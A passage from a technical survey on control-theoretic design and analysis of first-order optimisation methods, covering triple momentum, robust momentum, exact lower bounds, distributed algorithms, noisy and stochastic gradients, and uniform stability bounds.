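For κ = 100 and κ_E = 1,000, the algorithm needs about 2,300 iterations per decimal digit of accuracy with ℓ = 1 and 115 with ℓ = 20. The total number of multiplications stays the same, but the number of gradient evaluations falls by a factor of 20. Raising ℓ further does not help, because the first term then determines the rate. In the experiments, which included logistic regression, doubling ℓ from 1 to 2 halved the number of iterations, consistent with the formula when the constraints limit the rate.

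*Automated algorithm design for convex optimization problems with linear equality constraints* (Ozaslan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related design that keeps the rate at 1 − 2/(κ+1) if κ_E is less than κ/2. Each iteration uses one gradient and one multiplication each by E and Eᵀ. For κ = 2,000 and κ_E = 100, the design is guaranteed to gain a decimal digit of accuracy about every 2,300 iterations. The best known guarantee for gradient descent-ascent, a standard method for such problems, is a digit about every 930,000 iterations. *Chebyshev polynomials meet Nevanlinna-Pick interpolation* removes restrictive assumptions from this line of work, and one of its algorithms attains an optimal lower bound.

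### Algorithms on networks

In distributed optimisation, each agent in a network knows only its own function, and the agents work together to minimise the sum of these functions. In *Frequency-Domain Analysis of Distributed Optimization*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use interpolation to design algorithms for this setting. According to *Optimal Parameter Design for DIGing on Minimizing Unweighted Sum of Squares* (2026), the resulting algorithms need a lot of memory and communication.

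The alternative is to fix a simple algorithm and optimise its parameters. In DIGing, each agent keeps an estimate of the solution and an estimate of the average gradient. At each step it averages both with its neighbours' values, moves its solution estimate in the direction opposite to its gradient estimate, and adds the change in its own gradient to the gradient estimate. *Optimal Design of Distributed Inexact Gradient Tracking* gives the exact worst-case rate of a slightly generalised version with the best parameters, over all functions in S(m, L) and all networks with Laplacian eigenvalues in a given range.

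The proof first finds the best rate on quadratics, which is a lower bound for the whole class, and then shows that the same parameters achieve it on the whole class. Quadratics are therefore the worst case, as they are for gradient descent, which is DIGing with a single agent. At κ = 100, the rate is 0.984 even if every agent communicates equally with every other, slightly slower than gradient descent's 0.980. If the largest Laplacian eigenvalue can be ten times the smallest nonzero one, the rate is 0.993, and each decimal digit of accuracy takes 318 steps, compared with 139 at 0.984.

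## How are faster and sturdier algorithms designed with these tools?

The LMI takes an algorithm's matrices as given and tests a rate. The simplest way to design an algorithm is to run this test on many candidates and keep the best one. Lessard and colleagues did so for the family

ξₖ₊₁ = ξₖ + β₁(ξₖ − ξₖ₋₁) − α∇f(yₖ), yₖ = ξₖ + β₂(ξₖ − ξₖ₋₁).

Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 gives gradient descent, β₂ = 0 gives heavy-ball and β₁ = β₂ gives Nesterov's method. The transfer function is

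G(z) = −α((1+β₂)z − β₂) / ((z − 1)(z − β₁)).

Every convergent algorithm must have a pole at 1. The other pole, the zero and the gain are free, so these three parameters describe every explicit algorithm with two state variables per dimension, up to a change of coordinates.

For each κ and each level of gradient noise, Lessard and colleagues computed the certified rate at every point of a large grid and kept the smallest. As the noise went to zero, the best rate approached the rate Nesterov's method attains on quadratics, which is better than that method's guarantee on S(m, L). With gradient errors of up to 1%, the number of steps grew roughly like κ^0.5, as it does for Nesterov's method. With errors of up to 50%, it grew like κ^0.75, still more slowly than for gradient descent, where it grows like κ.

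A grid search is slow and gives no formulas. With 100 values for each of three parameters, there are a million candidates. Running twenty 10-millisecond bisection tests on each candidate would take more than two days for a single κ and noise level.

### Triple momentum

Van Scoy, Freeman and Lynch (2018) found the best noise-free member of this family by hand in *The Fastest Known Globally Convergent First-Order Method for Minimizing Strongly Convex Functions*, using the frequency-domain multiplier test. The weighted off-by-one constraint has the multiplier M(z) = 1 − ρ²/z = (z − ρ²)/z, and the test requires M·p_L/p_m to have a positive real part on the circle |z| = ρ. They chose the roots of p_L and p_m and read off the angles.

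If p_L has a root at 0 and p_m has one at ρ², these two roots cancel the multiplier. One root of each polynomial is left. Place them at −ρ and ρ, the two ends of a diameter:

p_m(z) = (z − ρ)(z − ρ²), p_L(z) = z(z + ρ).

By Thales' theorem, every other point of the circle sees this diameter at exactly 90°, so the real part is zero at every frequency. The pole of G at 1 then determines ρ. Since D(1) = 0 in pₖ = D − kN, p_L(1) must be κ times p_m(1), which gives 1 + ρ = κ(1 − ρ)(1 − ρ²), or κ(1 − ρ)² = 1. Hence

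ρ = 1 − 1/√κ.

Matching coefficients gives the parameters

α = (1+ρ)/L, β₁ = ρ²/(2−ρ), β₂ = ρ²/((1+ρ)(2−ρ)).

The method also has a third momentum term, which affects only the output:

xₖ = ξₖ + β₃(ξₖ − ξₖ₋₁), with β₃ = ρ²/(1−ρ²).

The method is called triple momentum because it has three momentum parameters, β₁, β₂ and β₃. For a condition number of κ = 100, the convergence rate is ρ = 0.9, the step size is α = 1.9/L, and the momentum parameters are β₁ = 0.74, β₂ = 0.39 and β₃ = 4.26.

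The frequency theorem requires a strictly positive real part, so it does not prove that this method converges. Van Scoy and colleagues give an algebraic proof instead. Put the minimiser at the origin and let σₖ be the weighted off-by-one expression, (uₖ − myₖ)ᵀ(L(yₖ − ρ²yₖ₋₁) − (uₖ − ρ²uₖ₋₁)). Substituting the recursion shows that, for every k ≥ 1,

‖xₖ₊₁‖² = ρ²‖xₖ‖² − σₖ/(mL).

This is an identity, and it holds whatever the gradients are. Weighting and summing the steps as in the LMI proof, with s₀ as the constraint's first term, gives

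‖xₖ‖ ≤ ρᵏ⁻¹ √(‖x₁‖² + s₀/(mL)).

The purpose of β₃ is to make the energy in this proof a plain squared distance. The sequence ξ converges at the same rate, but its errors were larger in the simulations.

On the parabolas whose gradients have slopes m and L, σₖ is zero, so each step multiplies the output's error by exactly ρ. The certified rate is therefore the true worst case. The table compares this rate with earlier guarantees on S(m, L) at κ = 100. The step counts ignore the constant K.

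| Method and guarantee | Rate | Steps to shrink the error to 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, α = 2/(L+m) | 0.980 | 691 |
| Nesterov, textbook proof | 0.949 | 262 |
| Nesterov, off-by-one certificate | 0.928 | 185 |
| Triple momentum | 0.900 | 131 |

Van Scoy and colleagues describe triple momentum as twice as fast as Nesterov's method, but for large κ about a third of that improvement in rate comes from comparing it with a loose bound on Nesterov's rate. Nesterov's true worst-case rate for large κ is about 1 − 2/(3√κ), so triple momentum is about 1.5 times as fast.

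The method's formulas need both m and L, and m is often unknown. In a simulation with L = 10,000 and a true m of 1, the method still converged when tuned for m = 2, 5 or 10, but more slowly.

### The exact limit

The lower bound from quadratics, r = (√κ−1)/(√κ+1), left room for a method up to twice as fast as triple momentum. Drori and Taylor closed this gap with non-quadratic functions in *On the oracle complexity of smooth strongly convex minimization* (2021). They construct a list of points, gradients and function values that satisfies the interpolation conditions, then turn it into a function with an explicit formula. They choose the list so that each gradient reveals only one new direction. A method that moves only along past gradients therefore stays in a small subspace, far from the minimiser. If a method leaves this subspace, an adversary can rotate the function so that leaving does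 not help.

For a starting distance R, the resulting bound says that no deterministic method can guarantee a distance below R/√(1 + A_N/κ) after N gradient evaluations, where A₀ = 0 and

Aₖ₊₁ = [(1 + 1/κ)Aₖ + 2 + 2√((1 + Aₖ)(1 + Aₖ/κ))] / (1 − 1/κ)².

For N = 1, the bound is (κ−1)/(κ+1) times R, which one optimal gradient step achieves. For large N, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/√κ per step. The bound applies to functions of at least 2N + 1 variables and covers methods that change their parameters or use all past gradients. Triple momentum therefore has the best possible rate on S(m, L), although it stores only one earlier point.

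The constant in triple momentum's guarantee can be improved. Drori and Taylor quote the guarantee as √κ(1 − 1/√κ)ᴺR, which at κ = 100 falls to 10⁻⁶R after 153 steps. *An optimal gradient method for smooth strongly convex minimization* (Taylor and Drori, 2021) gives the Information-Theoretic Exact Method (ITEM), which meets the lower bound exactly for every N. With the same rate but a constant of about 1.7 instead of 10, ITEM needs 137 steps. Its parameters change from step to step, so it is not a fixed linear system, but they tend to those of triple momentum.

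ITEM also works when m = 0, whereas triple momentum needs m > 0. According to the monograph *Acceleration Methods* (2021), how to generalise either method is an open question.

### Robust momentum

With triple momentum, the real part of M·p_L/p_m is zero at every frequency, so the guarantee has no margin. Cyrus, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Accelerated Optimization Algorithm for Strongly Convex Functions*, require the real part to equal a constant ν ≥ 0 instead. This leaves one free parameter, which is the rate ρ itself. The robust momentum method uses

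α = κ(1−ρ)²(1+ρ)/L, β₁ = κρ³/(κ−1), β₂ = ρ³/((κ−1)(1−ρ)²(1+ρ)),

for any ρ from 1 − 1/√κ to 1 − 1/κ, and its margin is

ν = (1+ρ)(1 − κ(1−ρ)²)/(2ρ).

The fast end of the range is triple momentum, with ν = 0. At the slow end, the zero of G cancels the pole at β₁, leaving gradient descent with α = 1/L. The table shows how the algorithm changes between these two ends for κ = 100.

| ρ | αL | β₁ | β₂ | ν | Steps to 10⁻⁶ |
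|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.736 | 0.388 | 0 | 131 |
| 0.92 | 1.23 | 0.787 | 0.640 | 0.376 | 166 |
| 0.95 | 0.488 | 0.866 | 1.78 | 0.770 | 269 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.980 | 49.3 | 0.995 | 1,375 |

Slowing convergence from a rate of 0.90 to 0.92 takes about a quarter more steps and gives more than a third of the largest possible margin ν.

In the time domain, ν appears in the energy inequality

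Vₖ₊₁ ≤ ρ²Vₖ − ν‖uₖ − myₖ‖²,

where V is a multiple of a squared distance plus the quantity q from the off-by-one constraint. The last term is not needed for the rate. It is a reserve that can absorb errors in the gradients or in the assumed values of m and L. At κ = 10, Cyrus and colleagues lose the guarantee for triple momentum once gradient errors exceed 13% of the gradient's length, and larger values of ν raise this limit.

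### Searching for the algorithm and its proof together

Both designs fix the multiplier in advance. Searching by computer for the algorithm and the multiplier together would be better, but the obvious formulation is not convex because it multiplies unknowns together. In the LMI, P multiplies the matrices Â and B̂, which are now also unknown, and the frequency-domain test contains the product of M and W = p_L/p_m.

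An example at a single frequency shows how this product causes trouble. Suppose M has phase 60° and W has phase −120°, both with magnitude 1. Their product has phase −60°, so its real part is positive and the test succeeds. It also succeeds for the mirror image, with phases −60° and 120°. But the average of the two designs has M = ½ and W = −½, whose product is −¼, so it fails the test, whereas a solver for convex problems relies on averages of solutions being solutions.

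Michalowsky, Scherer and Ebenbauer (2019), in *Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms*, treat algorithm design as a standard control engineering problem, with the algorithm as the controller and the gradient as the uncertain part of the plant. They derive convex conditions for designing algorithms with a prescribed convergence rate, and can also limit how much gradient noise adds to the variance of the output. Their algorithms may have any number of state variables, and the output may differ from the point where the gradient is evaluated, as in triple momentum. They prove that such an algorithm can come to rest at every possible minimiser x⋆ if and only if a single linear map takes each x⋆ to a state that the state matrix A leaves unchanged and at which the output and the evaluation point both equal x⋆.

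For a single function, the multiplier can be an unknown as well. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the loop having only one input and one output. Scherer and Ebenbauer developed this approach further, and the idea behind it fits in a few lines. Take H = M·W as the unknown in place of W. For a fixed ρ and a causal multiplier, the requirements are:

- H is analytic for |z| > ρ, with a positive real part.
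- H(∞) = 1, because M(∞) = 1 and an explicit algorithm has W(∞) = 1.
- H(1) = κM(1), because the pole of G at 1 means W(1) = κ.
- The weights in M are nonnegative and satisfy ρ⁻²h₁ + ρ⁻⁴h₂ + … ≤ 1.

None of these contains a product of unknowns, so the average of two solutions is again a solution. Once H and M are known, dividing gives W, and the algorithm is G = (1 − W)/(L − mW).

This problem is small enough to solve without a computer. The Schwarz–Pick inequality, which gave the bound for quadratics, says that a function like H can rise from 1 at infinity to at most (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) at z = 1. The condition on the weights means that they add up to at most ρ², so M(1) is at least 1 − ρ². Together,

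κ(1 − ρ²) ≤ (1+ρ)/(1−ρ),

which simplifies to ρ ≥ 1 − 1/√κ. Equality requires h₁ = ρ² and H = (z+ρ)/(z−ρ), and these give triple momentum. So among all fixed linear algorithms, however much memory they have, none has a better certificate from causal multipliers. Comparisons with points further back do not help either. Robust momentum is the solution in which H has the constant real part ν on the circle.

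### Using more knowledge of the function

Since no method can beat 1 − 1/√κ on S(m, L), a faster one must use more information about f. The extreme case is a quadratic f, for which heavy-ball reaches a rate of 0.818 at κ = 100. Michalowsky and colleagues show how to include other kinds of structure in the design conditions, such as f being a sum of single-variable functions, which makes its second-derivative matrix diagonal. They report that algorithms tailored to such structure have better rates than standard ones.

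Smoothness can also help. Van Scoy and Lessard (2025), in *The Fastest Known First-Order Method for Minimizing Twice Continuously Differentiable … Functions*, assume only that the second derivatives exist and are continuous. Such a function is nearly quadratic close to its minimiser, so any convergent method eventually converges at its rate on quadratics. The method therefore needs a good rate on quadratics, but on the rest of S(m, L) it only has to converge, at any speed.

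C²-Momentum belongs to the three-parameter family. Its parameters give p_m a double root at ρ and p_L a root at −ρ, which keeps all roots within radius ρ for every slope between m and L. The off-by-one multiplier at ρ = 1 then proves convergence from any starting point. For κ below 9 + 4√5, the method is heavy-ball with its usual tuning. For larger κ, the smallest ρ that passes the test is the root of a polynomial of degree seven, and it is always below 1 − √(2/κ). At κ = 100, this ρ is about 0.849, so a reduction by a factor of 10⁶ takes about 85 steps, compared with 131 for triple momentum. For large κ, triple momentum takes at least about √2 times as many steps.

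This gain appears only in the long run, after a number of steps that depends on the function. Every function in S(m, L) can be smoothed by averaging over small balls, as the heavy-ball counterexamples were, and this hardly changes the gradients that the algorithm uses in its first N steps. For any fixed number of steps, the worst case over the smoothed functions is therefore no better than over the whole class, so the faster rate cannot hold for all of them with a single constant K.

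### Algorithms over networks

Often the objective is a sum of functions, and the algorithm accesses each one through a communication channel that delays or distorts the signals. Miller and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every convergent algorithm in this setting is a cascade of an internal model, which the communication network determines, and a core that contains all the design parameters. For one function and a perfect channel, the internal model is the accumulator 1/(z − 1). The core is −α for gradient descent and −α((1+β₂)z − β₂)/(z − β₁) for the three-parameter family.

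When the objective is a sum of several functions, the internal model must also ensure that all the gradients are evaluated at the same point. For example, the sum of f₁(x) = ½(x − 2)² and f₂(x) = ½(x − 4)² has its minimum at 3. Suppose the channel to f₁ doubles every constant signal, like the leaky tank from the first section. An algorithm that sends the same number v through both channels evaluates f₁ at 2v and f₂ at v. It settles when (2v − 2) + (v − 4) = 0, which gives v = 2, so it evaluates the functions at 4 and 2, neither of which is the minimiser. The correct internal model sends v/2 to f₁ and v to f₂, so both functions are evaluated at v and the algorithm settles at 3.

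Miller and colleagues find these factors by solving linear equations called the regulator equations. If an algorithm and its network do not satisfy them, the algorithm fails on at least one quadratic problem. The equations also require the core to pass nothing on to the accumulator at the minimiser of a sum, where the individual gradients cancel without being zero. Several standard methods have cores without memory, including gradient descent and Douglas–Rachford splitting (a method for sums of two functions that may have kinks), and three numbers are enough to describe each of them.

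Delays leave the accumulator unchanged but make stability harder to achieve. If each gradient arrives one step late, gradient descent becomes xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ₋₁). On a parabola with curvature λ, the eigenvalues of this iteration are the roots of z² − z + αλ, and the limit on the step size falls from 2/L to 1/L. At κ = 100, the step size that is optimal without delay now makes the error grow by about 41% per step. The best step size for the delayed loop gives a rate of κ/(κ+1) on quadratics. At κ = 100, that means 231 steps per decimal digit of accuracy, compared with 115 without delay.

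A core with more memory performs much better under delay. Two separate copies of triple momentum can run in alternate steps, so that each copy receives its gradient before its next update. This gives a rate of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 on all of S(m, L), or 44 steps per digit. However, alternating copies suits one particular delay, and a designer facing several channels with different delays and memories needs a systematic search.

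For such networks, the search for a core and its certificate is still not convex. The multipliers and the unknown part of the algorithm are now matrices separated by the network's fixed matrices, so in general a single new unknown like H can no longer replace both. Miller and colleagues propose two ways to handle this, both combined with bisection on ρ. The first is a local search over cores of a chosen size. The second alternates between two convex problems, improving the algorithm with the multipliers fixed and then the multipliers with the algorithm fixed. To make these steps convex, they use a larger internal model, which generally produces algorithms with more state variables. Either search can stop at a design that is only locally optimal. Its certificate is still valid, but it does not show how much faster another algorithm could be on the same network.

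## What do the certificates say when gradients are noisy?

Most of the certificates so far assume that the algorithm receives the exact gradient. In practice the gradient may contain an error because it comes from finite differences, a simulation or a sample of the data. If the error is proportional to the gradient, it vanishes at the minimiser, so a method can still converge, though perhaps more slowly. If the error has a constant size, the iterates end up scattered around the minimiser, and the analysis must determine how widely.

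### Errors proportional to the gradient

Let g be the true gradient and u the measured one, with ‖u − g‖ ≤ δ‖g‖. Squaring this condition and rearranging gives

(u − (1−δ)g)ᵀ((1+δ)g − u) ≥ 0,

which, as Lessard and colleagues point out, is a sector constraint with slopes 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The loop now contains two uncertain components in series, so the LMI gains one signal and one multiplier. The proof works for random errors and for errors that an adversary chooses.

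Suppose the error always makes the gradient too long by a fraction δ. On the parabola with slope L, a step of gradient descent then multiplies the distance to the minimiser by 1 − α(1+δ)L. With α = 2/(L+m), this factor is −1 or lower when

2(1+δ)κ/(κ+1) ≥ 2, that is, when κ ≥ 1/δ.

An error of 1% therefore prevents convergence when κ is 100 or more, which agrees with the limit Lessard and colleagues found numerically. Optimally tuned heavy-ball fails at the same κ, because its step size is also κ/(κ+1) times the stability limit.

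With α = 1/L the factor is only −δ. Gradient descent then converges on all of S(m, L) for any error below 100%, and the proof is short. Smoothness gives

f(y − u/L) ≤ f(y) − gᵀu/L + ‖u‖²/(2L) = f(y) − (‖g‖² − ‖u − g‖²)/(2L).

The last bracket is at least (1−δ²)‖g‖², and strong convexity implies that ‖g‖² is at least 2m(f(y) − f(x⋆)). Each step therefore multiplies f(y) − f(x⋆) by at most 1 − (1−δ²)/κ.

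Gannot (2019), in *A frequency-domain analysis of inexact gradient methods*, derives the exact rate for every step size below 2/((1+δ)L):

ρ = max(1 − (1−δ)αm, (1+δ)αL − 1).

With the best step size, gradient descent with relative gradient error δ has the same guaranteed rate as exact gradient descent on a problem with condition ratio κ(1+δ)/(1−δ). For κ = 100, a 50% error raises the ratio to 300, so each decimal digit of accuracy takes 345 steps instead of 115. *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions* (2025) gives guarantees without assuming strong convexity, up to the same step-size limit.

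These results need more than the sector constraint. Under that constraint alone, the gradient at κ = 100 can point up to 78.6° away from the line through the minimiser. An error of 19.8% can turn it by another 11.4°, making it perpendicular to that line, so that no step along the measured gradient brings the iterate closer to the minimiser. Gannot's guarantee for functions that satisfy only the sector constraint requires δ < 2√κ/(κ+1), which is 19.8% here. With α = 1/L it requires δ < √(2/(κ+1)), or 14%. On functions in S(m, L), a single step can also increase the distance to the minimiser, but the argument above shows that f still falls.

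Triple momentum is much more fragile than gradient descent with α = 1/L. Gannot certifies its convergence for

δ < (√κ+1)/(4κ − 3√κ + 1),

which is 3.0% at κ = 100 and about 1/(4√κ) for large κ. The limit is exact. If the measured gradient is always too long by this fraction, one eigenvalue of the loop on the parabola with slope L reaches −1.

For Nesterov's method with its standard tuning, Lessard and colleagues computed convergence rates for gradient errors δ between 5% and 50%. The computed rate worsens only a little at moderate κ, but beyond some value of κ that depends on δ, the analysis no longer guarantees convergence. Part of this loss reflects a real failure of the method, since on quadratics, gradients that are always too long make it fail at δ = 1/(1+2β), which is 38% at κ = 100 and approaches one third for large κ.

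Smaller errors can cause failure through resonance. An example is f(x) = ½λ‖x‖² in two dimensions, with an error equal to the true gradient scaled by δ and rotated by a fixed angle. At a suitable angle, the error pushes the iterates at the frequency at which they already oscillate. The method is most vulnerable when λ is near 2L/√κ, where for large κ it fails once δ exceeds about 2√2/κ^(1/4). An error of 10% is enough at κ ≈ 640,000. Functions that are not quadratic may fail earlier. Reducing α or β raises the threshold, though reducing β also slows convergence. The robust momentum method of the previous section includes a margin for such errors.

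### Random noise of constant size

Now let the measured gradient be u = g + w, where w has mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate and is independent from step to step. (From here on, σ is the noise level.) The steady-state variance is the long-run average of the expected squared distance to the minimiser. For gradient descent on f(x) = ½λx², the recursion is

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − αλ)xₖ − αwₖ.

Since wₖ is independent of xₖ, the variance v follows vₖ₊₁ = (1−αλ)²vₖ + α²σ². It settles where both sides are equal, at

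v = α²σ²/(1 − (1−αλ)²) = ασ²/(λ(2 − αλ)).

With λ = σ = 1 and α = 0.1, the variance is 0.053, so the iterates are typically about 0.23 from the minimiser. A step size of 0.01 reduces this distance to 0.07 but makes the initial approach ten times slower.

On a quadratic in several dimensions, the variances along the eigenvectors add up, so the steady-state variance depends on all the eigenvalues, whereas the worst-case rate depends only on the smallest and largest. For gradient descent on any function in S(m, L), a noise-free step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most ρ. The steady-state variance per dimension is therefore at most α²σ²/(1−ρ²), and a parabola attains this bound.

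Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2019), in *Robustness of accelerated first-order algorithms for strongly convex optimization problems*, solve the corresponding equations for momentum methods. Heavy-ball on a parabola with slope λ has the variance

v = ασ²(1+β) / (λ(1−β)(2(1+β) − αλ)).

With both methods optimally tuned, the variance of heavy-ball is (κ+1)/(2√κ) times that of gradient descent for every λ. At κ = 100 the ratio is 5.05. Mohammadi and colleagues also consider noise that enters the iterates directly, without the factor α. The ratio at the same κ is then 1.81, because heavy-ball's larger step size no longer amplifies the noise.

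The ratio for Nesterov's method depends on the slope. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to f(x) = ½(x₁² + 100x₂²), so κ = 100, with gradient noise of variance 1 in each coordinate.

| Method and tuning | Rate on quadratics | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Mean excess of f over its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, α = 1/L | 0.990 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 0.0075 |
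| Gradient descent, optimal | 0.980 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.505 |
| Nesterov, standard | 0.900 | 0.0264 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| Nesterov, optimal | 0.885 | 0.0307 | 0.0005 | 0.041 |
| Heavy-ball, optimal | 0.818 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 2.55 |

Optimally tuned Nesterov has three times the variance of optimally tuned gradient descent in the shallow direction, but much less in the steep one. Errors in the steep direction dominate the function value, so Nesterov's method does twelve times better by that measure. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that the function value does not show the large variance in the shallow direction. The comparison also depends heavily on the step size. Gradient descent with α = 2/(L+m) is close to its stability limit in the steep direction, but with α = 1/L it has a smaller mean excess than either version of Nesterov's method.

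For a fixed number of variables and a fixed L, the variance of gradient descent with α = 1/L grows like κ. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, for heavy-ball and Nesterov's method, any tuning with a rate of 1 − c/√κ or better has a variance that grows at least like κ^1.5. When the number of variables grows along with κ, the variance of Nesterov's method can grow no faster with κ than that of gradient descent. This happens in some large networks whose nodes average their values, because most eigenvalues are far from the smallest one.

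To extend the analysis of Nesterov's method to non-quadratic functions, one solves an LMI for an energy V that satisfies Vₖ₊₁ ≤ Vₖ − ‖xₖ‖² without noise. Noise then adds at most a fixed amount of energy per step on average. Since V cannot become negative, the long-run average of ‖xₖ‖² cannot exceed that amount. A quadratic energy with only the sector constraint fails for large κ, so Mohammadi and colleagues add the function value to V. They prove that the worst variance over S(m, L) is at most 4.08 times the variance on the parabola whose gradient has slope m. For large κ, the variance on that parabola is about √κ/2 times that of gradient descent with the same step size.

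### Speed against variance

Heavy-ball with its optimal tuning is both faster and noisier than gradient descent, so a fairer comparison gives the two methods the same rate. Van Scoy and Lessard (2021), in *The Speed–Robustness Trade-Off for First-Order Methods with Additive Gradient Noise*, set α = (1−ρ)²/m and β = ρ². On quadratics heavy-ball then has rate ρ, for any ρ from (√κ−1)/(√κ+1) up to 1, and its worst variance per dimension is

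σ²(1 − ρ⁴) / (m²(1+ρ)⁴).

Gradient descent with convergence rate ρ has variance σ²(1−ρ)/(m²(1+ρ)). At the same rate, heavy-ball's variance is (1+ρ²)/(1+ρ)² times as large, a factor close to ½ when ρ is close to 1. For example, when ρ = 0.980 and m = σ = 1, the variance is 0.0050 for heavy-ball and 0.0100 for gradient descent. Momentum therefore reduces the noise at equal speed, and the extra noise of accelerated methods comes from their speed.

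When ρ is close to 1, both variances are nearly proportional to 1 − ρ, so halving the variance doubles the number of steps needed per digit of accuracy. No tuning of heavy-ball avoids this trade-off entirely, since Mohammadi and colleagues show that its variance on quadratics is at least σ²(1−ρ)/(64m²).

Van Scoy and Lessard also study two larger classes. For functions that satisfy only the sector constraint, extra memory cannot improve the certified rate of gradient descent, but it can lower the variance without worsening that rate. For S(m, L), they propose a family of methods with one tuning parameter, whose fastest member is triple momentum. In *Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms*, Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2022) present two families of methods for quadratics, which both stay within constant factors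 of the best trade-off for noise in the gradient and in the iterates.

With constant parameters, the error levels off at a steady-state value above zero. Removing this remaining error requires shrinking step sizes, and even then, as Van Scoy and Lessard recall, no method can reduce the expected squared error faster than 1/k after k steps. Gradient descent with step sizes proportional to 1/k already achieves this rate, so acceleration helps mainly in the early phase, while the error is still large compared with the noise. One practical schedule keeps the parameters constant until progress stalls, then switches to a tuning that is slower but less sensitive to noise.

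Small steps average out independent errors but do not remove a bias. If the measured gradient is always off by the same vector e, the algorithm can settle only where ∇f = −e. That point can be as far as ‖e‖/m from the minimiser, whatever the step size and momentum. *Accelerated Gradient Methods with Biased Gradient Estimates* (2025) measures sensitivity to such errors with the H∞ norm from control theory. This norm is the largest factor by which a loop can amplify an error sequence, whose size is the square root of its summed squares.

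### Stochastic gradients as a randomly switching system

The variance of noise from sampled data, including minibatches in neural-network training, depends on the current point. If f is the average of n functions f₁, …, fₙ, one per training example, stochastic gradient descent picks an index i at random and takes the step xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇fᵢ(xₖ). In the feedback-loop form, all n gradients are inputs and the matrix B selects one of them, so B changes at random from step to step. In methods that also store old gradients, A changes too, because each step overwrites a different stored gradient.

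Control theorists call a linear system with randomly switching matrices a jump system. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Optimization Methods Using Jump System Theory* (Hu, Seiler and Rantzer, 2017) combines jump system theory with quadratic constraints on the gradients. The energy after a step is now an average over the possible matrices, which is still linear in P, so the search for P remains an LMI. Individual steps may increase the energy as long as the average falls. For example, if each step multiplies a scalar error by 1.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, the expected squared error is multiplied by 0.845 per step.

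For stochastic gradient descent, a short calculation gives the form of the bound. Put the minimiser of f at the origin, and assume that f is strongly convex with constant m and that each fᵢ is convex with slopes up to L. Let σ⋆² be the average of ‖∇fᵢ(0)‖², which measures how much the examples disagree at the minimiser. Averaging over i gives

E‖xₖ₊₁‖² = ‖xₖ‖² − 2α∇f(xₖ)ᵀxₖ + α² · (average of ‖∇fᵢ(xₖ)‖²).

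Split each ∇fᵢ(xₖ) into ∇fᵢ(0) and the change since then. Co-coercivity bounds the changes, so the last average is at most 2L∇f(xₖ)ᵀxₖ + 2σ⋆². Strong convexity gives ∇f(xₖ)ᵀxₖ ≥ m‖xₖ‖². For α < 1/L, combining these inequalities and chaining k steps yields

E‖xₖ‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ‖x₀‖² + ασ⋆²/(m(1−αL)), with ρ² = 1 − 2αm(1−αL).

The first term decays at a linear rate, and the second is a noise floor roughly proportional to the step size. If f₁(x) = ½(x−1)² and f₂(x) = ½(x+1)², each step with α = 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 and adds or subtracts 0.1. The true steady-state variance is 0.053, and the bound gives a floor of 0.111. If all the fᵢ share a minimiser, σ⋆ is zero and the floor disappears. Some methods that store old gradients remove the floor even when the minimisers differ.

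### Replacing one training example

The same kind of argument can show how much a trained model depends on a single example. If replacing one of the n training examples and rerunning the algorithm changes the expected loss on any test point by at most ε, the algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ε, and a small ε limits overfitting.

For gradient descent on the full training set, the constant follows from the contraction argument. Assume that every example's loss is in S(m, L) and that its gradient has length at most G in the region the iterates visit. (No such bound can hold everywhere, because the gradient of a strongly convex function grows without limit.) At any point in this region, the average gradients of the two training sets differ by at most 2G/n. If α ≤ 1/L, each step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − αm and adds at most 2αG/n. The distance therefore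 never exceeds 2G/(mn), and the losses differ by at most 2G²/(mn). Hardt, Recht and Singer had proved a bound of this form for stochastic gradient descent.

Li and Daescu (2026), in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, seek such a bound for Nesterov's method, assuming that the loss is strongly convex and smooth with bounded gradients. For long runs, their stated ε is proportional to Gκ^(1/4)/(L√n), so a hundred times more data would reduce it by a factor of 10. An earlier bound by Chen, Jin and Yu falls as 1/n, so the same increase would reduce it by a factor of 100. Li and Daescu's bound falls more slowly because their proof tracks a squared distance. The replaced example comes up with probability 1/n, so it adds a term proportional to 1/n to the expected squared distance, and taking the square root leaves 1/√n.

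The printed proof has a gap. It requires the energy, which in the notation used here is β²‖Δxₖ₋₁‖² + c‖Δxₖ‖², to shrink whenever both runs use the same example. Here Δx is the difference between the two runs and c is any positive number. If Δxₖ₋₁ = 0 and Δxₖ = 1 on the parabola with slope m, the next difference is 2(1 − 1/√κ). This is at least 1 for κ ≥ 4, so the energy grows for every choice of c. At κ = 100 it more than triples. The measured difference fell roughly like 1/√n in experiments using logistic regression on 50 to 400 examples, but this does not fix the proof.

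The analysis also covers only quadratics, because it follows one eigenvector with a fixed slope. Li and Daescu propose an LMI to automate the search for an energy, but they do not solve it. The LMI uses only constraints that hold at each step separately, which are too weak for Nesterov's method at large κ. The off-by-one constraint solved this problem in the convergence proofs, but it requires the gradient difference Δu to be the gradient of one fixed function of Δy, the difference between the points where the two runs evaluate their gradients. Quadratics meet this requirement because Δu = QΔy. For other functions, Δu also depends on where the two runs are, so the off-by-one constraint need not hold for the differences.

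## Which problems outside smooth, strongly convex minimisation can be handled?

So far the loop has contained the gradient of one fixed function in S(m, L), and the minimiser could lie anywhere. Many problems break one of these assumptions because they have constraints, because the objective has kinks or flat regions, or because it changes while the algorithm runs. Each case affects a different part of the loop or of the LMI.

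### Constraints and kinks

Suppose the objective is f(x) + h(x), where f belongs to S(m, L) and h is convex but not necessarily smooth. For example, h could be |x|, or it could be zero on a permitted set and infinite outside it, which turns it into a constraint. Algorithms usually handle h through its proximal operator:

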